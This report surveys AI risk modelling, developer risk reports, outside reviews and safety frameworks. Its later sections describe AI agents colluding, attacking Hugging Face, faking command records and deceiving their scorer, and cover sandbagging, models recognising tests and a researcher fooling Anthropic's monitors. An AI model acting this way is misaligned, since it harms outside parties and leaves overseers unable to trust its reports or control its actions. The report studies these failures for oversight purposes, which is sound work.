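Many of the inputs are rough. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assumed there were 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide, then estimated what share matched the scenario in group size, target size and method. They estimated attempts per group in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200 because they had most confidence in the first, which was based on how much work ten people can do. As a check, they scaled the scenario's ransom payments up to all affiliates and got about $600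 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The similar totals make the overall size plausible but don't confirm the individual inputs, since overestimating the number of groups and underestimating the attempts per group would cancel out.

#### Benchmark scores as inputs

The calculation uses two benchmarks to measure AI ability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Murray and colleagues asked experts what each factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones. They then calculated the risk for the best systems of October 2025 and for a system that had mastered the benchmarks.

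They improvised a way to convert a score into a level of ability. The best BountyBench agent they knew of had solved the tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The real agent had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

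Some inputs are also barely related to what they are supposed to predict. Murray and colleagues linked the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench, which has no negotiation tasks, because it at least tests cryptography. AISI's cyber ranges might provide better inputs for the technical steps, since they cover a long stretch of an attack.

#### Human and simulated experts

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so risk modellers have to estimate the connection using judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this approach by noting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

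SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. Some also appeared to make mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

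The nine experts covered only that one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as, for example, a malware engineer or a threat analyst. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

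#### The results and their spread

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' estimates of the annual loss in full.

| AI available to criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that masters both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

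The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The first row's most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the other figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The second row is probably closer to the abilities of systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardened range.

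Average losses with the AI of October 2025 were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. They were below it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts attributed these decreases to AI tools hindering skilled attackers. However, they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of its very high values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore an artefact of the method, and the same effect may have hidden some of the increase in other scenarios.

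No single factor drove the increases. Murray and colleagues divide an increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of the factors' growth. In the invented example above, this attributes 44% of the increase to extra attempts and 56% to the easier second step. A defender can use such a breakdown to decide whether to prepare for more attacks or for more effective ones. Murray and colleagues think their results can help set such priorities, but recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

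The calculations also leave out safeguards that could limit criminals' access to the AI's abilities, and they don't model in detail how defenders would respond. Safeguards and defenders' responses would both reduce the losses, and the effect of safeguards could be large. If safeguards kept four-fifths of the criminals in the invented example from getting any help, AI would add $5.4 million a year in losses instead of $27 million.

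### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has a record of the worst AI disasters from which to calculate their frequency. The Reactor Safety Study, published four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, faced a similar problem. It estimated the probability of rare accidents from the rates of more common failures, such as those of pumps, which engineers can test thousands of times. This method works less well for AI, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often hide the successful ones.

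An expected loss can also hide the events that matter most. The $45 million in the example could come from 22 or 23 ordinary attacks a year, or from a one-in-1,000 chance of a $45 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to judge such extreme events intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

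Disagreement among experts is another reason for doubt, and the biology trial shows that even a panel's combined forecast can be badly wrong. Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers, unlike descriptions such as "high risk", at least let experts see exactly where they disagree.

Large errors also matter less for some questions than for others. If each attack in the invented example cost $6 million instead of $2 million, both totals would triple, but the loss with AI would still be 2.5 times the loss without it. A risk model can therefore be fairly informative about how much worse AI makes a problem even if it is wrong about the problem's size. Errors in the estimated uplift, however, would change that ratio.

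A deeper difficulty is that attackers and AI agents, unlike a pump, can act on purpose. A criminal who meets an obstacle may try another route. If defenders in the example cut the second step's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 and the criminals carry on as before, the expected loss falls from $45 million to $22.5 million. If the criminals find another route that works 40% of the time, the loss falls only to $36 million.

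Analysts can include such responses when they know something about how criminals behave. This is much harder for an AI agent that evades its own controls. If two monitors each miss 1% of accidental errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss one error in 10,000. But an agent that had learned what both monitors look for might get past both nearly every time. Propensity tests could supply some of the missing probabilities, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, is meant to cover loss of control as well as cyber, biological and other risks, though SaferAI has tested it most extensively on cyber. At present the approach is much better suited to misuse by people than to AI systems acting on their own.

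### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. SaferAI's nine scenarios don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, and its method can't estimate the risk from an entirely new kind of attack. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the central weakness of current risk analysis for advanced AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They call the mistake of looking only at past events the Lucretius problem.

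They start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events that have occurred by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events occur at random at a constant rate, the expected annual loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss per event. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year, but there is an 82% chance that a given decade passes without one. An analyst who relied only on the record of such a decade would estimate the risk as zero.

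Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly to identify events that no one had imagined before. The writers and underwriters should work independently, which would keep people from assigning probabilities to their own stories. The scenarios should explain what causes each step and what might stop it. This detail can show that a frightening story depends on several unlikely events, so the process could lower some estimates as well as raise others.

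Carpenter and colleagues cite American terrorism insurance as a precedent. In 2024 the federal programme that supports it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, an event that has never happened. But the insurers had the location, the size of the explosion and the wind direction, and the request they quote was only for losses. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an imagined disaster, which is easier than estimating its probability.

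Underwriters would have no more data on AI catastrophes than anybody else, so their probabilities would also be judgements. The scenarios must not overlap, or the total would count the same disaster twice. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't ensure that every scenario has been imagined. Its main advantage over a fixed list is that somebody would be responsible for continuing to add scenarios.

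### What modellers consider unsolved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to set out the open questions in the field. They compared SaferAI's scenario method with a proposal that uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk, and concluded that neither is ready for use at scale. Four of the authors work at SaferAI, so some of those raising doubts about quantitative methods are also developing them.

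Some of the questions are about the risk models, such as how to structure them, how much detail they need and how many possible harms they should cover. Others are about evidence, such as how to question experts and how to combine their answers with test results. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

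Validating a risk model may be the hardest of these problems. If a model gives a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe, ten years without one are almost no evidence against that estimate. Assessors can check inputs that can be observed more often, such as the number of attacks or the average recovery cost, but these also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in ransomware could come from better AI models, weaker policing or a higher price for cryptocurrency.

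The remaining questions are who should build risk models, who should check them, and how much to publish when a detailed attack scenario could help criminals. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and organisations that can keep the estimates up to date. Touzet and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A developer could also use the results as evidence in a safety case.

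Keeping the estimates current would take a lot of expert time. SaferAI's Delphi study took weeks or months for a single scenario, and the AI systems it treated as the state of the art are now more than a year old. The main practical argument for simulated experts is that they can produce thousands of estimates quickly. Before anyone relies on them, researchers would need to test them on questions with known answers and find out why their estimates of quantities were so much lower than the human experts'.

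## Developers' own risk reports and their outside reviews

SaferAI put dollar figures on its scenarios. Developers know far more about their own models, but they mostly make their case about the risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic began with a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later take on. They concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic made risk reports a standing part of its safety policy.

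The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with three threats: misaligned models, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument on misalignment is the most formal of the three.

### The argument on misalignment

The threat is that a model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could quietly put little effort into safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. The assessment mainly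 concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic then distinguishes misalignment that its staff have already seen from misalignment they may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly

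chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would lead to × chance that nobody stops it

Anthropic's judgements about these factors are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would lead to | Chance of stopping the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No estimate | Somewhat likely |
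| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm | Low, allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

Anthropic argues that the known misalignment in its models arises because they are trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and that it has seen no sign of hidden aims. It concedes that a model holding back effort would be hard to detect. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber testing.

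Anthropic gives four reasons why it thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, did not show it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Such misalignment would require ordinary training to produce behaviour that appeared only after training ended. The alignment assessment, a large set of tests and reviews of a model's behaviour, did not find it. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are probably the weakest reason, because they show only that the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create are easy to see. Anthropic said it became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

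The argument that models don't have context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, because a rare behaviour will appear in fewer tests. Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

If a model did try, Anthropic expects to stop it. The company reasons that the model would probably make several attempts, many of them in monitored settings, and that the monitors would catch at least one and staff would then act. But a model that knew where monitoring was missing could make all its attempts there. Gaps in coverage can also last a long time. The Next Web reported that the gap in the biological safeguards on contractors' conversations lasted eleven months.

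The argument also depends on two other claims. The first is that the eight pathways cover the important possibilities, which is supported largely by Anthropic's own staff having thought hard about them. The second is that nobody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model, because this would be hard to hide and few people would have a motive.

### Why covert capabilities matter most

Most of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for certain things and did not find them, which is informative only if Anthropic would have found them had they been there. Anthropic's most important claim is therefore that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit their behaviour.

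An example with invented figures shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any tests, that a model has a severe hidden misalignment, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 1.1%. If the model is good at hiding its misalignment and the tests would catch only 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.2%.

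The claim would fail if researchers found that a model can plan a long sequence of actions without any sign of this in its written reasoning, that it can tamper with monitoring records without leaving a trace, or that it recognises tests much more often than it mentions them. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more frequent test recognition as limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities or propensities change suddenly as models grow.

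Progress in AI is also likely to weaken the claim. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason for thinking that it could not undermine its alignment assessment. Longer time horizons make that reason less convincing, although METR's tasks don't measure how well a model can hide what it is doing.

In its final judgement, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It considered a rating of very low still defensible on the evidence. Anthropic later explained in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had raised the rating because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In April, it had rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". These terms have no fixed sizes, so readers can tell that Anthropic's estimate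 rose but not by how much.

A critic at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the April argument that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. The critic thinks the reliability of current assessments isn't crucial yet, because a model of that ability seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the April decision, but it gives little support to a similar argument about a much stronger model.

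### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the main threat to evidence about propensity, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for its duration. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, then

observed rate of bad behaviour = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model behaves badly in 0.4% of tests overall, but it recognises 90% of the tests and never behaves badly in those. Its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test is then 4%, ten times what the testers observed. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

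A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, provided early evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. The training may well have worked, but some of the improvement could have come from the models recognising the tests.

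By 2026 evaluation awareness was limiting what developers could conclude about models they were about to release. Apollo, for example, declined to treat its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. Evaluation awareness can also distort capability tests, because a model with a misaligned motive could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

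Anthropic's recent system cards describe tests built from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure to make them harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring whether a model is aware of being tested are imperfect. Counting how often a model mentions a test misses cases where the model detects the test but doesn't mention it.

A model's writing can also mislead in the other direction. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to Anthropic, its actions were consistent with knowing the setting was real. When staff edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The edited version was itself a test, so it can't settle what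 the model believed, but it makes the original behaviour harder to dismiss as an honest mistake about the setting.

As a result, Anthropic says it will also keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, especially those based on monitoring models in actual use. Monitoring avoids the problem of an artificial setting, but only if the model can't tell which of its actions the monitors see.

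### Risk reports and safety cases

The August argument has much of the form of a safety case, with a main conclusion, supporting claims, evidence and stated limitations. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of argument typical of safety cases for frontier AI: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). Anthropic uses all three, but they are less independent than they look, because if a model did have strong covert capabilities, the inability argument would be false and the evidence for the other two would be much weaker.

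A safety case must define "safe enough". Anthropic's report instead described the risk of several models, used inside and outside the company, and rated it low. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, a month after the period it covered ended. The company does a separate review before it starts using a model internally, but it did not need the published report to do so.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to require safety cases before large training runs continue, which is earlier than a review before release. Modern training lets agents act on computers, so harm can occur during a run. A safety case is harder to write at this stage because a developer can test a saved version of the partly trained model but has to predict what more training will add. A sound case for continuing would probably depend more on containment and on stopping points chosen in advance than on a claim that the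 finished model will be harmless. Somebody would also have to judge whether the case was good enough, and a developer that judged its own would have the same conflict of interest as one that writes its own risk report.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about misaligned reasoning that might go undetected, which is also the most important weakness in the August argument.

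METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is also fairly favourable about the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report. It describes the evidence as generally clearly represented, but says more analysis could improve it in some places. METR reviewed the original version of 11 February and then another version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version.

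The reviewers were much more critical of the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not mean that the reviewers found the risk to be high.

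METR reviewed the misalignment and automated-research sections of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but not whether Anthropic selected and described that evidence fairly. Anthropic had a right of veto but made no redactions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

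In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement could affect Anthropic's decisions.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. Anthropic's policy refers to progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The estimate includes models newer than those of July, and its baseline period already had some AI assistance. Even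 so, the interval includes values well below and well above two. With evidence like this, a developer that acts only when it is confident that a model has crossed the line can continue, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out a crossing must respond.

METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had said in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a company's tests no longer register improvement, it has little basis for insisting that a model is below a threshold.

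Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with other findings that informed the conclusions on risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

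### One assessment across four companies

METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, presented in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which was published in May. METR examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents used inside a company run without its permission or control. It assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March, with the access to internal models and private information described earlier.

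Assessing companies over a fixed period, rather than each model before its release, can cover models while they are used only internally. Developers use models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some of them. Anthropic, for example, said it had no plans to release Model 2.

The most direct test targeted the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents for severe misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting in place of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that models of the time would find it very hard to evade the monitors.

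The attack shows that the monitors were weak against a capable person who could plan in private. METR's reassurance therefore holds only if a model has to plan in monitored text, which is close to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. The test also covered only Anthropic's monitors, so it gives no direct evidence about those at Google, Meta or OpenAI. A stronger model could change the result even if the monitors stayed the same.

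### From findings to decisions

A developer's safety framework is its policy for managing severe risks, and it is supposed to specify what happens after a finding. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the High level in a category such as cybersecurity needed strong safeguards before release. A model that reached the Critical level also needed them during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the standard for that level.

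GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

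The threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI also acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had done with its biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The designation doesn't establish whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. Astra's later unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations don't affect its level either, because the level is defined by capability and the attacks concern the model's propensity to act outside its instructions.

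Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work. It also dropped the promise to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

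The argument for the change is that a pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead. But a commitment that depends on competitors' progress is weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a company has the strongest reason to take risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the new policy's design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument". He thinks the policy ultimately depends on trusting Anthropic, since the company can change the contents at any time. Outside reviews matter more under the new policy because so much depends on the quality of an argument that Anthropic writes and judges itself.

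The August report changed the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2). A revision can improve a poorly designed threshold. But when a developer revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders need the old wording, the new wording and the result under each to tell whether the risk assessment or the standard has changed.

### Scoring the frameworks

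In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to assess how much such policies commit companies to do. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February rewrite.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best developer on every criterion. It was 54% overall.

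| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The part that includes risk modelling had the lowest median score. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a limit, a developer can write a detailed risk report and still have no agreed point at which the risk is too high. Companies often qualified important actions, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider".

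The criteria are open to dispute. They follow a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. All six authors worked at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models. A company will score badly if it declines to set a numerical limit because it believes nobody can yet estimate these probabilities usefully. The 200-fold range in SaferAI's own ransomware estimate gives that belief some support.

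The peer ceiling also shows only that each practice is feasible on its own, since at least one company has adopted it. A single company might still find it difficult to adopt all of them together. The gap is easier to criticise in governance, where established industries offer precedents and companies don't have to solve a scientific problem first. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores would be poor under any plausible weighting.

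Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score. They measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore score well for promises it ignores, or badly despite careful work it never wrote down. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to avoid precise promises and may make the frameworks vaguer.

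David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy had to include changes to their culture as well as specific rules or new laws. This is one person's account, but he knew both the published reports and the company.

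## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and other incidents during tests

Unlike a test, an incident investigation starts with harm that a model has already done or nearly done. Investigators use records to work out which models took part, what they were trying to achieve and why nobody stopped them. For AI agents, the most useful records are transcripts, which contain the commands an agent ran and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, called its chain of thought.

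In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what the agents did and why.

### The attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone.

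Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. They divided the work of finding a way to fool the program that would score them. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, and by early the next morning they had reached private repositories and database records. A large share of the agents then stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

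Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face could see from those records what the attacker had done to its systems, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that could explain why.

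### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR on contract. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample would have under-represented agents that used the message board but did not attack Hugging Face. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages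 and files, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because if the true share were 97%, the investigators would still trace all 100 messages about one time in twenty.

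Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with a description deliberately written to sound innocent.

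GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The investigators believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But three people could not have read all the records in six days, so the practical alternative was to read a much smaller sample.

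### The findings and their reliability

Some of METR's findings were checked more than others. The last column of the table shows how much weight to give each one, based on the checks and caveats that METR describes.

| Finding | Evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | A copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts | High, since the transcripts cover nearly all of the board's activity |
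| About 700 took part in the attack | The same records, read mostly by AI agents | Fairly high for the scale, though some may have taken part only briefly |
| Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked | AI-assigned labels for the reasoning of 100 agents | Moderate, because METR did not check the labels in detail and the motives overlapped |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | AI scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, and quotations | Strong evidence that it happened often, but no precise rate |
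| At least 96 transcripts contain faked command records | An AI scan of all transcripts | Reliable as a minimum, since the scan missed some known cases |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | AI scans of all transcripts | Lower, because METR could not rule out more serious cases |

In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later found a different main motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

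Most of the agents joined the attack to get around such a check, but OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR had labelled, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% were mostly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or transcripts. The earlier explanation was therefore partly right. The motive affects the remedy, because restricting access to the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them and wants to manipulate the scoring.

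Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their instructions. One described attacking outside infrastructure as "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR's scan found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

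Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. A tester who ran each agent alone could not have seen this. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training.

The faked command records matter because investigators rely on transcripts, and an agent could fake a record to make it look as if it had run a different command. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR considered it unlikely that agents had done this on a large scale without leaving signs, though the most successful forgeries would be the hardest to find.

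### Comparison with OpenAI's account

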